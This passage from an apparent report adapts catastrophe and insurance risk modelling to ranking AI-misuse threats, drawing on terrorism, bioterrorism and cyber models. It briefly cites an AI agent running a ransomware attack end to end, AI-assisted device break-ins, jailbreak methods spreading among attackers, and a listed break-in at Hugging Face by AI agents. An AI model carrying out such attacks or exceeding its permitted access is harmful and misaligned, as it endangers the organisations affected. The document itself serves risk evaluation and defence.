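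The hazard module transfers least well, because attackers choose their targets. Where a storm hits does not depend on how strong the roofs are, so a modeller can estimate hazard and vulnerability separately and multiply them. Suppose half of all sites have protection that cuts an attack's chance of success from 40% to 10%. If attackers pick sites at random, the average chance is 25%. If they can tell which sites lack protection and attack those, it is 40%, the same as if no site were protected. A misuse model therefore needs a rule for how attackers choose, and the modeller should test at least random choice and choice of the weakest target.

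### A five-row event table

A real catalogue has thousands of events, but five are enough to show how the results behave. The category and all its numbers are invented.

| Event | Yearly rate | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Yearly rate of events at least this deadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that harms one small group | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.6111 |
| Attack on a crowded site | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.1111 |
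| Attack on several sites | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.0111 |
| Harm that spreads through a region | 0.001 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.0011 |
| Harm that spreads worldwide | 0.0001 | 5 million | 500 | 0.0001 |

Multiplying each event's rate by its death toll and adding the results gives an expected annual harm of 625 deaths. The last two rows account for 600 of these, or 96%. A fifty-year record has a 95% chance of containing neither event, and the events in the other three rows cause 25 deaths a year. Someone who averaged a typical record would therefore underestimate the harm by a factor of 25.

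Each rate is a product of several estimates. The fourth row's 0.001 might come from two attempts a year, a 5% chance that the attacker obtains a working weapon, a 10% chance that the attacker uses it effectively and a 10% chance that the harm then spreads through a region. Splitting the rate up this way lets different specialists check different steps, but the errors multiply. If all four estimates are half their true values, the true rate is 16 times the estimated one.

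The last column gives the exceedance curve. Each entry adds the rates of all events of that size or larger, so for 1,000 deaths it is 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0111. To turn a rate into the chance of at least one such event in a year, the modeller calculates 1 − e^(−rate), which is almost equal to the rate when the rate is small. The chance is 1.1% for 1,000 or more deaths, 0.11% for 100,000 or more and 0.01% for 5 million or more.

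The 1-in-100-year loss is the largest loss with a yearly chance of at least 1%. Here it is 1,000 deaths, because an event that size meets the 1% threshold but one with 100,000 deaths is less likely. The 1-in-1,000-year loss, which uses a 0.1% threshold, is 100,000 deaths.

### Which output to report

Suppose new evidence halves the rate of the worldwide event, from 0.0001 to 0.00005. Expected annual harm falls 40%, from 625 deaths to 375. The chance of at least 1,000 deaths is still 1.1% and the chance of at least 100,000 is still just above 0.1%, so neither return-period loss changes. They would also stay the same if the worldwide event kept its original rate but killed 50 million people instead of 5 million, although expected annual harm would rise from 625 deaths to 5,125.

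A return-period loss is one point on the curve and doesn't show how much worse losses can get beyond it. Insurers can accept this more easily than governments can. According to NAIC, insurers use such losses to decide how much reinsurance to buy, and regulators use the 1-in-100-year loss to set capital charges for hurricanes and earthquakes. Policy limits cap what an insurer has to pay, and its shareholders lose nothing more once it is insolvent. The public has no such protection, so for them the most important fact in the table is the difference between 5 million and 50 million deaths.

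For ranking, the main output should therefore be expected annual harm, shown with each row's contribution. Readers can then see that one row accounts for 500 of the 625 deaths and know which assumption to question. Tail value at risk, the average loss in a chosen share of the worst years, is a useful second figure because it includes all losses beyond the chosen point. For the worst 1% of years it is about 61,000 deaths, and it falls to about 36,000 when the rate of the worldwide event is halved. Return-period losses are still useful for planning, such as deciding how many hospital beds a city should be able to add.

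As with the dollar value of a death, the evaluator can publish the rate at which two categories swap ranks. If another category causes 400 deaths a year, the invented category ranks above it when the worldwide event happens more often than about once in 18,000 years (a yearly rate of 0.000055). The table uses a rate of once in 10,000 years, and no evidence could reliably distinguish between the two rates, so the order of the categories is unknown.

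The estimate also depends on the number of simulated years. Modellers usually calculate expected harm as the average loss per simulated year. In a run of 10,000 years, there is a 37% chance that the worldwide event never occurs, which would give an estimate of about 125 deaths a year, and a 26% chance that it occurs at least twice, which would give 1,125 or more. With so few rows, modellers can avoid this problem by multiplying each row's rate by its deaths and adding the results. A larger model needs about a million simulated years, in which the worldwide event would appear around 100 times, to reduce the standard error of that event's share of the estimate to 10%.

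To estimate marginal risk, the evaluator runs the whole model twice, with and without AI. A small change in the mix of attacks can matter more than a large change in their number. Suppose AI turned 1% of the smallest attacks into the regional event. Expected harm would rise by 500 deaths a year, or 80%, but the expected number of small attacks in a decade would fall only from 5 to 4.95. The regional event would still occur less than once in 160 years on average, and both return-period losses would again stay the same.

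### Near misses and altered versions of past events

Near misses are one of the few sources of evidence for the rates in the upper rows. On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with almost 290 people on board, but the bomb failed to detonate properly and nobody else was seriously hurt. A database of deaths would record zero for this attack, but if explosives experts had judged that such a bomb had a 30% chance of destroying the aircraft and killing everyone on board, it would count as about 87 expected deaths.

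In counterfactual analysis, analysts take a real event, change details that were largely a matter of luck, and estimate how much harm each version would have done. The weights of all the versions must add up to one, so that together they count as one event. For example, one failed attack in 20 years has a yearly rate of 0.05. If 60% of its versions kill nobody, 30% kill 50 people and 10% kill 300, it contributes 0.05 × (0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 300), or 2.25 deaths a year.

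The versions must also include better outcomes, such as one in which an alert guard stops an attack that actually succeeded. Analysts who imagine only worse outcomes will overestimate the harm. The method still depends on their judgement, since they choose the versions and the weights, but it makes that judgement easier to inspect.

The nuclear industry has a more formal approach, called precursor analysis, which estimates the chance that a near-accident would have become an accident. Wheatley and colleagues give the example of Fukushima Daini, a power station that the 2011 tsunami struck along with nearby Fukushima Daiichi. Daini kept one external power line and avoided a complete blackout. They ask whether it was better than Daiichi or just lucky. An analyst would answer by estimating how often a tsunami of that size would cut the last line, and what the remaining safety systems would then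 do.

Near misses are useful only if somebody records them. One commercial database of operational losses lists only breaches with losses above $100,000, so it leaves out a flaw that exposed millions of records but that nobody exploited. Almost-successful attacks also seem to go unreported more often than accidental exposures. Wheatley and colleagues suggest a simple severity scale for cyber incidents, modelled on the eight-point scale that nuclear operators use. Reports would omit confidential details so that companies could file them quickly. AI companies could use a similar scale for cases where a user got dangerous help past the safeguards but did no harm, or where a company closed an account shortly before an attack.

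A recent case shows how an evaluator might apply the method to AI. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, 2026), a report from the cyber-modelling firm CyberCube, describes an unsophisticated criminal who used AI tools to break into more than 600 Fortinet network security devices in at least 55 countries in January and February 2026. The attacker exploited weak passwords and exposed login pages, and there was no sign that they exploited flaws in the devices themselves. In one altered version, the attacker also has a working exploit for an unknown flaw, so good passwords no longer protect anyone. In another, the attacker wants to cause disruption instead of making money.

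The second case is JadePuffer, an operation in July 2026 that Laux and colleagues call the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent. The agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then stole passwords, moved through the network, encrypted a company's database and demanded a ransom. In an altered version, the operator would run a thousand copies of the agent at once. To estimate the harm, the evaluator would need to know how many organisations ran unpatched Langflow that month and how many had backups, both of which are measurable, unlike the yearly rate of such attacks.

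### Fixed disaster scenarios

When insurers can't justify an estimate of how often an event will happen, they often describe the event in detail and estimate what it would cost. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market where groups of investors called syndicates take on risks, makes some of these exercises compulsory. *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* lists 11 scenarios, including a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake, terrorism and cyber risks, for which every syndicate must report its estimated losses. Each syndicate must also define two scenarios of its own, covering large potential losses that the others don't. Syndicates must report on more specialised scenarios, such as an aircraft collision, only if the estimated loss exceeds a threshold.

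The scenarios can limit how much business a syndicate takes on, even without probabilities. Under the 2026 guidelines from Lloyd's, if a syndicate has its own internal model, its loss in a scenario may not exceed 80% of the sum of its assessed capital and forecast profit before reinsurance, or 30% after. If that sum is £100 million, a windstorm that would cost £90 million before reinsurance exceeds the £80 million limit, however unlikely the storm is. The syndicate then has to take on less business in the storm's path.

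AI developers could use the same structure as Lloyd's. An outside body would write a few compulsory scenarios with fixed details: the attacker's skill, budget and purpose, the target, and the time before anyone responds. Each developer would estimate how much its model would add to the harm, with safeguards on and off, and would write two further scenarios based on its own model's strengths. Readers could compare developers' estimates for the compulsory scenarios because the details would be the same. The outside body could also examine what happens if an attacker uses several companies' models together, as Lloyd's adds up the losses of all its syndicates.

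Scenarios alone cannot rank threats by expected harm because they do not include rates. A biological scenario with 100,000 deaths and a fraud scenario with $2 billion of losses give the severity of each event but not its likelihood. Pairing scenarios with experts' estimates of their likelihood is one way to supply the missing rates. Companies may also prepare for the published scenarios and neglect others, which is one reason to review the list regularly, as Lloyd's does.

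According to its guidance on the 2027 business plans, Lloyd's is moving from premium income alone to risk-based data to decide which non-natural catastrophes are material. Premium income measures how much insurance a syndicate sells, which can be a poor guide to how much it could lose. Ranking categories of AI misuse by the number of suspicious conversations would have the same weakness, because the count doesn't measure how much harm each category could cause.

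### Losses that occur together

The event table treats each attack as separate, but many attacks share a cause. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a ransomware shutdown this year. If the shutdowns are independent, about 10 hospitals shut down in an average year, and the chance of 50 or more is practically zero. If half of each hospital's risk instead comes from one software supplier that they all use, there is a 0.5% chance that all 1,000 shut down together. The 1-in-200-year loss is then all 1,000 hospitals, even though the average is still about 10 a year.

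Correlation leaves expected harm unchanged only if the harm from each shutdown doesn't depend on how many hospitals shut down at once. But ambulances can take patients elsewhere when one hospital closes, and they can't when all of them do. Suppose an isolated shutdown causes one death and a general shutdown causes five deaths per hospital. Expected deaths are then about 10 a year if the shutdowns are independent and about 30 if the hospitals share a supplier. Property insurers call a similar effect demand surge, which NAIC describes as a temporary rise in the cost of labour and materials after a catastrophe.

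Wheatley and colleagues found signs of clustering in the number of large hacks. If hacks were independent and occurred at a steady average rate, the variance of the count would equal its mean. For breaches of more than 10,000 records, the variance was 2 to 3.5 times the mean, even after they allowed for a rising trend. They also cite a survey in which 44% of 600 firms had suffered a significant breach through a vendor.

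AI adds possible common causes that affect many targets or help many attackers at once. Laux and colleagues point out that thousands of organisations now depend on a handful of AI models, so one compromised model could affect all of them. A newly published method of getting past a model's safeguards would help every would-be attacker in the same week. Multiplying separate yearly averages would miss these common causes. The simplest way to include them is to add each one to the catalogue as an event with its own rate, and to raise the rates of all the attacks that depend on it while it lasts.

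### Several models, and tests of each one

Two competent modelling firms can produce very different loss estimates for the same buildings. NAIC says that estimates vary because data and assumptions differ, and that a new version of the same model can also change them dramatically. Estimates vary more among newer models, such as those for wildfire, than among hurricane models. Cyber vendors differ even in how they define a scenario. Terrorism modellers have so few past events that they have to use judgement to estimate the frequency, place and severity of attacks. A model of AI misuse would be newer than any of these and would have less data.

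Insurers often respond by combining models. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association estimated its 1-in-100-year loss for the 2025 hurricane season from three models, giving one half the weight and the other two a quarter each. These weights are themselves a judgement, since the template for the next season's recommendation leaves them blank for a committee to fill in.

In a heavy-tailed category, that judgement can decide the ranking. Suppose three models estimate 50, 200 and 1,500 deaths a year. The average is 450 with half the weight on the lowest estimate and a quarter on each of the others, and 583 with equal weights. A rival category with 500 deaths a year would rank above the first average and below the second. The highest estimate contributes most of both averages, so choosing the weights mostly means deciding how far to trust that one model. As with competing tail models, the evaluator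 should show all three results, and add an average only if a decision requires a single number.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021) sets professional requirements for American actuaries who use catastrophe models, including models of terrorist acts and pandemics as well as storms. Actuaries must consider whether a model suits its intended purpose, whether the historical data represent the range of reasonable outcomes, and whether experts are known to disagree. They must also disclose how far they relied on experts and what adjustments they made to the output. To validate a model, they may compare its output with past observations and other models, and check whether its results are consistent with each other and respond reasonably to changes in the inputs.

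Past observations can test only the event table's rows for smaller events. The first row predicts five small attacks in a decade. If that rate were right, a decade without any would have only a 0.7% chance, so seeing none would be good evidence that the rate was too high. The worldwide event would almost certainly be missing from the record even at ten times its assumed rate, so a model can match the record closely and still be badly wrong about most of the harm.

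Comparing the rows provides a limited check on them. Between 100 and 1,000 deaths, the exceedance rate falls tenfold, which corresponds to a tail index of 1. Between 100,000 and 5 million deaths, it falls elevenfold for a fiftyfold increase in size, which corresponds to 0.61. The modeller has to explain why the tail becomes heavier. The reason may be that the largest events involve contagion, since Cirillo and Taleb's index for natural epidemics was about 0.62. If the category were truck bombs, that explanation would not apply, and the modeller would have to remove the last two rows.

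A sensitivity test changes one input at a time and recalculates the result. Halving the rate in the first row lowers expected harm by 0.4%, compared with 0.8% for the second or third row, 8% for the fourth and 40% for the fifth. If the goal is to rank by expected harm, research money should go to the assumptions behind the fifth row, such as how far the harm could spread and how soon anyone would notice. Changing one rate at a time can also make the total look more stable than it is, because some inputs affect every row. Twice as many attempts would double all five rates and the expected total of 625 deaths.

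### CyberCube's event families

A catalogue can also fail by leaving out an entire kind of event. A report from CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, proposes six families of AI events as a starting list. The next table lists them, with a judgement of how far each one concerns deliberate misuse.

| Event family | Examples in the report | Deliberate misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | Copyright claims over training data; privacy violations | Rarely |
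| Output generation failure | False or defamatory answers | Rarely |
| Automated decision failure | Wrongful denial of medical cover; the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Rarely |
| AI physical perils | Self-driving car crashes; design of biological agents | Partly |
| Adversarial exploitation | Deepfake fraud; automated hacking | Mostly |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | Poisoned or unavailable AI models | Partly |

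Laux and colleagues built these families for insurers, who need to know which policy will pay. They provide a grid of the six families against 11 types of insurance, and each insurer marks every square as covered, excluded or unclear. Grouping a car crash with a malicious biological design makes sense for that purpose, since both can injure people, but a ranking of misuse threats needs separate rows for them because they have different causes and need different safeguards. The report's three example incidents for physical perils are two vehicle accidents and a factory robot that fell on a worker, so they provide no evidence of how likely or how deadly a biological attack would be.

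The family for adversarial exploitation is more useful to an evaluator. Its examples include the Fortinet break-ins, JadePuffer and the fraud at the engineering firm Arup, where an employee made 15 transfers totalling about $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. Laux and colleagues distinguish attacks tailored to one organisation, such as the Arup fraud, from attacks that could hit many at once, such as an AI-enabled worm. This is a good first division for an event table because the two kinds of attack probably have very different tails.

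CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* gives no yearly rates, severity distributions, exceedance curves or correlations between families, although the firm says on the report's web page that it covers "quantifying AI-driven insurance risk". The report also describes a basic problem with exposure data. An outside scan can show that a company uses a particular AI model, but cannot easily show what the company uses it for or what the AI is allowed to do without approval. Questionnaires help, though the answers quickly go out of date. An evaluator can use the six families to check a catalogue for gaps, but would still have to estimate every number in it.

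## What terrorism and cyber insurance models have shown

A catastrophe model of AI misuse has to predict what people will choose to do. Insurers have tried to do this for terrorism since 2002 and more recently for cyberattacks, and the US government has tried it for bioterrorism. Their models can estimate what a given attack would cost, but there have been too few large attacks to check the estimates of how often one will happen.

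### How insurers modelled terrorism after 2001

Before 11 September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, as Trout (2025) recounts in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport soon paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

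Major, in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, wrote that human intelligence and intent separate terrorism from other catastrophes. He proposed borrowing methods from wartime research, including game theory, the study of choices by people who respond to each other. Terrorists can adapt to defenses, but "[s]torms will not change course after you build a seawall" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2002).

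The modelling firm Risk Management Solutions (RMS) launched its terrorism model in September 2002. According to RMS's *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020), the model's key principle, that terrorists follow the path of least resistance, came from the terrorism scholar Magnus Ranstorp. Gordon Woo, the mathematician who designed the model, compared this to the flow of water (Insurance Journal, 2002). In such a model, extra guards at an embassy lead some attackers to choose a softer target, such as a hotel.

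*Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) compares the three main commercial models. Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, the reinsurance broker that owns one of them, Sunstone. Each model lists possible targets, simulates every suitable type of attack on each target, and multiplies the resulting loss by a yearly rate.

| | Sunstone | RMS | Touchstone |
|---|---|---|---|
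| Targets | About 1.3 million | About 7,000 | About 300,000 |
| Area | 241 countries | Cities in 7 countries | United States |
| Smallest bomb | Under 25 kg | 272 kg | 226 kg |
| Shootings | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Main source of frequencies | Attack records, adjusted by experts | Attack records, group trends and local factors | Expert panels and attack records |

RMS and Touchstone omit small bombs because they are unlikely to cause catastrophic property losses. Only Sunstone includes shootings and attacks with trucks, although Mitchell and Silke note that both have been common in the West in recent years. Omitting these attacks is reasonable for a property insurer, but it means that RMS and Touchstone can't help AI companies decide whether to pay more attention to shootings.

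### Where the frequencies come from

RMS assumes that a successful attack has happened, then divides the probability among scenarios by weapon, city and target type. Suppose 10% of successful attacks use a large truck bomb, 40% of those are in New York, and 5% of those hit hotels. A large truck bomb at a New York hotel then accounts for 0.2% of successful attacks. With one successful attack every two years, it would happen about once in 1,000 years, and with two a year, about once in 250. The attack rate doesn't affect how the scenarios rank against each other, but it could change how they rank against hurricanes or fraud.

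Sunstone relies more on the record of past attacks. It counts an attack in the past five years as 0.65 and an attack more than 25 years ago as 0.02, so two small bombings of police stations in a region, one in 2018 and one in 1990, gave a score of 0.67. Experts can then raise or lower the resulting frequency by up to 20%. Applied literally, this rule gives a score of zero to any kind of attack that has never happened, and a 20% increase leaves that score at zero. An evaluator of AI misuse can't use such a rule, because the record is empty for some of the most important categories.

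Mitchell and Silke's main criticism is that the records mostly contain attacks that at least partly succeeded. If police foil more plots one year, Sunstone cannot distinguish this from a fall in plotters. Touchstone partly allows for foiled plots. Its experts, from agencies such as the FBI and CIA, divide each type of plot into steps and estimate the resources, skill, time and chance of success for each step. This is the most useful of the three approaches for AI misuse, since a chatbot might make one step much easier and leave the others unchanged.

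Modellers have little data even on the size of CBRN attacks. The largest biological release in the RMS model weighs 75 times as much as the largest in Touchstone, and Mitchell and Silke find it difficult to justify the sizes in any of the models. Lyon reports in *Modelling the unthinkable* that Washington DC's insurance regulator objected in 2002 when the firm behind Touchstone put the city in its highest risk tier. The regulator said such models were inherently unreliable because there was too little data to quantify human behaviour.

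### What insurers use the models for

These models can be very useful to insurers who don't know how often attacks occur. Insurers often use them to find where they have insured too much property close together, typically within 250 metres. An insurer that finds $2 billion of cover inside one such circle can stop selling policies there, however unlikely an attack is. Woo explains in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* that before 2001 insurers set terrorism prices by supply and demand, and limited their losses by controlling these concentrations.

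Insurers also use the models to compare places. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) says insurers base their terrorism charges for workplace injury insurance at least partly on catastrophe models. Where they made this charge in 2025, it ranged from 0.3% of the premium in Vermont to 19% in Washington DC.

The same report concludes that the rarity of terrorist attacks makes both their frequency and their severity hard to model. Its figures show that the record is weak evidence of whether premiums are set at the right level. Insurers (excluding those that companies set up to insure themselves) earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, close to the $59 billion in 2024 dollars that the 2001 attacks cost insurers. If an attack of that size happens about once in 25 years, the premiums are roughly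 enough to cover it, before expenses and government help. If it happens once in 100 years, they are far more than enough. The chance of 23 years without such an attack is 39% in the first case and 79% in the second, so the quiet period favours the longer interval by only two to one.

Insurers can sell terrorism cover without trusting the estimated attack frequencies, because their losses are limited. The government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible once total losses from attacks it certifies as terrorism pass $200 million in a year. A $100 billion annual cap limits what insurers and the government pay together. Many insurers also exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks where the law allows. RMS has modelled losses of up to $625 billion for such attacks, more than six times the cap. Insurers have therefore avoided covering much of the tail that an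 evaluator of AI misuse most needs to estimate.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents to guide spending on biodefence. At the department's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in 2008. Parnell, Borio and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, summarise its findings in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008).

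The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain step. Experts estimated the probability that terrorists would choose a particular pathogen, obtain it, pick a particular target and so on, much as engineers estimate the chance that a part of a nuclear reactor will fail. Analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path and used disease models to estimate the casualties at its end.

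The committee's main objection was that the model treated an intelligent attacker as a random event. The probabilities it assigned to terrorists' decisions did not depend on the consequences of the attack, according to the National Academies text of the review. If new research showed that one pathogen would kill ten times as many people as experts had thought, the estimated harm would rise tenfold, but the estimated probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same. The model also left out the possibility that they would switch pathogens after the government stockpiled a vaccine.

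Parnell and colleagues also make a weaker argument, that multiplying many small probabilities makes every threat look insignificant. They say the method would have dismissed the 2001 attacks, because experts would have given a low probability to that particular target and weapon. But any precisely described attack is unlikely, and judging scenarios one at a time would miss the risk they pose together. A thousand scenarios that each have a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of killing 3,000 people add up to 30 expected deaths a year, although each contributes only 0.03.

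The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found other faults that could easily recur in a model of AI misuse. The disease models needed inputs that nobody had measured, even for anthrax, so their detailed results gave an illusion of precision. The committee also found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, and it advised against using the department's assessment as the basis for later ones or extending it to all CBRN threats. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also criticized the department's method for not indicating how worrying bioterrorism was compared with other threats.

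In 2010, a second National Research Council committee reviewed all of the department's risk analysis. It found that, so far, only the methods for natural disasters were adequate to support the department's decisions. It also advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk.

### Do probabilities suit an adaptive attacker?

DHS often calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, nearly the same formula as section one's N × P × h. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2008 that this product is misleading when its factors depend on each other.

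Suppose a stadium holds 1,000 people half of the time, when the guards are busy and an attack has a 40% chance of killing everyone inside. The rest of the time it holds 100 people, and the chance is 10%. Multiplying the average chance (25%) by the average crowd (550) gives about 138 expected deaths per attack. Calculating the expected deaths for each situation and then averaging them gives 205. But an attacker who watches the stadium will choose a crowded day, when the expected toll is 400.

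Working through the situations separately corrects the first error, but the attacker's choice still depends on the defence. Cox also pointed out that to decide where to spend money, the defender needs to know how much harm each safeguard would prevent after attackers had responded to it, which a high risk score does not show. He favoured models in which the defender considers each possible set of safeguards, works out the attacker's best response, and picks the set that leaves the least harm. The 2008 committee had proposed three models of this general kind, which predict the attacker's actions instead of relying on experts to estimate how likely each action is.

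In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic analysis, arguing that probabilities can describe an analyst's uncertainty about what an intelligent attacker will do and that event trees can still inform decisions. Game theory and other models of the attacker can help experts choose the probabilities. They thought no single method was likely to be enough.

Models of the attacker's best response need judgement too, since the analyst has to assume what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A model in which every terrorist has perfect information and wants to kill as many people as possible would predict far fewer stabbings than occur. Best-response models can therefore exaggerate how well attackers adapt, while analysts who use fixed probabilities assume that attackers don't adapt at all. Analysts can reasonably use probabilities to estimate the current risk, provided that they re-estimate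 them when they consider a new safeguard or AI capability.

Event trees can also be badly wrong when there is no attacker. A US government study in the 1970s estimated that a reactor would have a serious accident once every 20,000 years of operation. Trout reports that a 1981 study worked backwards from insurance premiums and found that insurers were assuming about one every 400 years, a rate 50 times higher, and that later accident data supported the insurers. An event tree's yearly rate therefore needs to be checked against outside evidence wherever it exists.

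### Modelled and actual cyber losses

The U.S. Treasury used a commercial cyber model to simulate three attacks on sets of policies built from insurers' reports. The last column of the table shows the average annual loss divided by the amount of cover.

| Attack | Insurers | Total cover | Average annual loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss | Annual loss per $1 million of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware through an email provider | 23 small | $173 billion | $20.5 million | $1.7 billion | $118 |
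| Mass cancellation of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity | 13 larger | $1.18 trillion | $117.8 million | $13.9 billion | $100 |
| Ransomware worm in a common operating system | 61 of all sizes | $1.84 trillion | $238.9 million | $49.2 billion | $130 |

The average annual loss from the worm is almost 12 times that from the email attack, but only about 10% higher per dollar of cover. Most of the difference comes from portfolio size, so ranking the three attacks by annual loss would mainly rank the groups of insurers.

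The worm scenario resembles WannaCry, which infected about 300,000 computers in 2017 and cost insurers about $60 million. The model gives a 1% chance each year of a loss of at least $3.3 billion, 55 times as much. Far fewer companies had cyber insurance in 2017, and a researcher stopped WannaCry early by finding a kill switch, so the gap doesn't show that the model exaggerates. The Treasury also ignored any exclusions in the policies. But one much smaller event provides almost no evidence for a 1-in-1,000-year loss of $49 billion.

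Insured losses are also a poor measure of total harm. WannaCry cost the economy about $4 billion, of which insurers paid about $60 million, or 1.5%. NotPetya cost $10 billion, of which insurers paid about $3 billion, or 30%. NotPetya cost insurers about 50 times as much as WannaCry, but its total cost was only about 2.5 times as high.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. In 2017, the year of both attacks, cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. But this ratio leaves out some of the largest NotPetya claims, which were made under other kinds of policies. Merck, for example, claimed its $1.4 billion loss under property policies. Cyber insurers also limit or exclude many catastrophic losses, as Trout acknowledges, so their low claims may reflect careful contracts rather than accurate estimates of the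 risk.

Published estimates of losses from a cyber catastrophe are hard to compare because they use different definitions. Trout lists one of $23.8 billion in insured US losses and another of more than $1 trillion in US economic losses over five years. Trout thinks that estimates might agree to within a factor of ten if their definitions matched. A fair comparison would run competing models on the same policies, which Mitchell and Silke recommend as the next step for terrorism models.

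The choice of statistical method can matter as much as the choice of scenario. In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) estimated tail indices from the Advisen loss data using several methods, some of which trim the largest reported losses because those figures may be inaccurate or may never have led to real payments. They then calculated the premium an insurer would need under each method. The same line of insurance could be affordable or uninsurably expensive, depending on the method.

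The average loss rises steeply as the tail index falls towards 1, so an analyst who trims the largest losses usually gets a higher index and a much lower premium. Trimming may be right if those losses are reporting errors, but if they are real, it removes the events that matter most. Evaluators should therefore publish the ranking with and without any losses they trim.

### How insurers treat AI losses in 2026

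Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither promises to pay for a kind of loss nor excludes it. NotPetya showed how expensive silent cyber cover could be, and AI creates the same problem. A company that loses money to a deepfake might claim under a crime policy written without deepfakes in mind.

Some insurers have responded with exclusions. Since January 2026, optional standard wording from the data firm Verisk has allowed US insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Others sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion piece prompted by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, predicts higher premiums, stricter wording and wider exclusions for cyber cover. It gives no loss data, and the Treasury's figures, which end in 2025, show the price of cyber cover falling.

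An insurer's decision to exclude a kind of misuse is weak evidence that the misuse is likely. Insurers may exclude a loss because it could hit thousands of customers at once, or because the average loss is impossible to estimate. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that when losses are so heavy-tailed that their mean is infinite, pooling more of them increases an insurer's risk, even if they are independent. An insurer may therefore refuse to cover a very rare event and readily cover a common one. Ranking threats by which ones insurers exclude would confuse how hard a threat is to insure with how much harm it is expected to cause.

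### What evaluators can borrow

Evaluators can most easily reuse the parts of these models that do not depend on how often people attack. They can borrow estimates of the damage from a specified bomb or worm, after replacing insured losses with total harm. They can also map where potential harm is concentrated. The equivalent of a 250-metre circle might be all the hospitals that use one software supplier. Touchstone divides plots into steps, which evaluators can use to test where an AI model helps an attacker.

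Rankings within a category are safer to reuse than rankings between categories. If an insurer's model ranks truck bombs in New York above truck bombs in Denver, that order holds whatever the total number of attacks, but it still depends on judgements about what terrorists want and on a list of attacks that insurers chose with property losses in mind.

Evaluators should not treat yearly rates, average annual losses or return-period losses from these models as measurements. If a ranking needs a rate, they can run the ranking with low, standard and high rates, much as RMS allows for reduced, standard and increased risk outlooks. Insurance prices are no substitute for a rate, because they also reflect competition, exclusions and government support.

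### An attacker who changes method

None of the borrowed figures show what happens after a safeguard blocks an attacker's preferred method, but a small model can include this. Suppose a group of attackers makes 10 attempts a year and always chooses the method with the highest expected number of deaths per attempt. All the figures in this model are invented.

| Method | Chance of success | Deaths if successful | Expected deaths per attempt |
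|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 40% | 50 | 20 |
| Poisoning | 10% | 150 | 15 |
| Shooting | 60% | 20 | 12 |

All 10 attempts are bombings, which cause 200 expected deaths a year. A new safeguard cuts a bomber's chance of success to 10%, or 5 expected deaths per attempt. If everyone carries on bombing, expected deaths fall to 50, so the safeguard prevents 150. If everyone switches to poisoning, expected deaths fall only to 150, so the safeguard prevents 50. The response of real attackers would probably be somewhere in between. If three carry on, five switch and two give up, there are 90 expected deaths and the safeguard prevents 110.

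The value of one safeguard therefore depends on the others. Blocking poisoning alone prevents no deaths, because nobody in this group uses it. Once the bombing safeguard has pushed everyone to poisoning, blocking poisoning too would push them to shootings and prevent another 30 deaths. A ranking based only on current harm would give poisoning no priority, even though it is the next method to block after bombing. Evaluators should assess safeguards in combination and recalculate the ranking after adding each one.

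The same model can estimate how many deaths AI would add. If a chatbot doubled a poisoner's chance of success to 20%, poisoning would cause 30 deaths per attempt and all 10 attackers would switch to it. Poisoning deaths would rise from zero to 300 a year, but bombing deaths would fall from 200 to zero. AI would therefore add 100 deaths a year, a third of the increase in poisoning deaths.

An attacker's next-best method may also be another AI model. If one company blocks requests about poisons but an open-weight model gives nearly as much help, the safeguard will prevent few deaths until other developers act too. The safeguard may still be worth having, because some attackers will not know how to run the other model, and any time spent looking for it gives police longer to find them.

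Real attackers also care about cost, publicity, ideology and the risk of arrest, so they may not rank methods by deaths. Evaluators can ask experts how attackers would rank the methods, then calculate the results with no, partial and full switching. They can also publish the share of attackers who would have to switch for a decision to change. In the example, if nobody gives up, the bombing safeguard prevents 150 deaths minus 10 for each attacker who switches to poisoning. If the same money could prevent 100 deaths elsewhere, the safeguard is better only when fewer than half of the attackers switch.

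## What published risk models of AI misuse estimate

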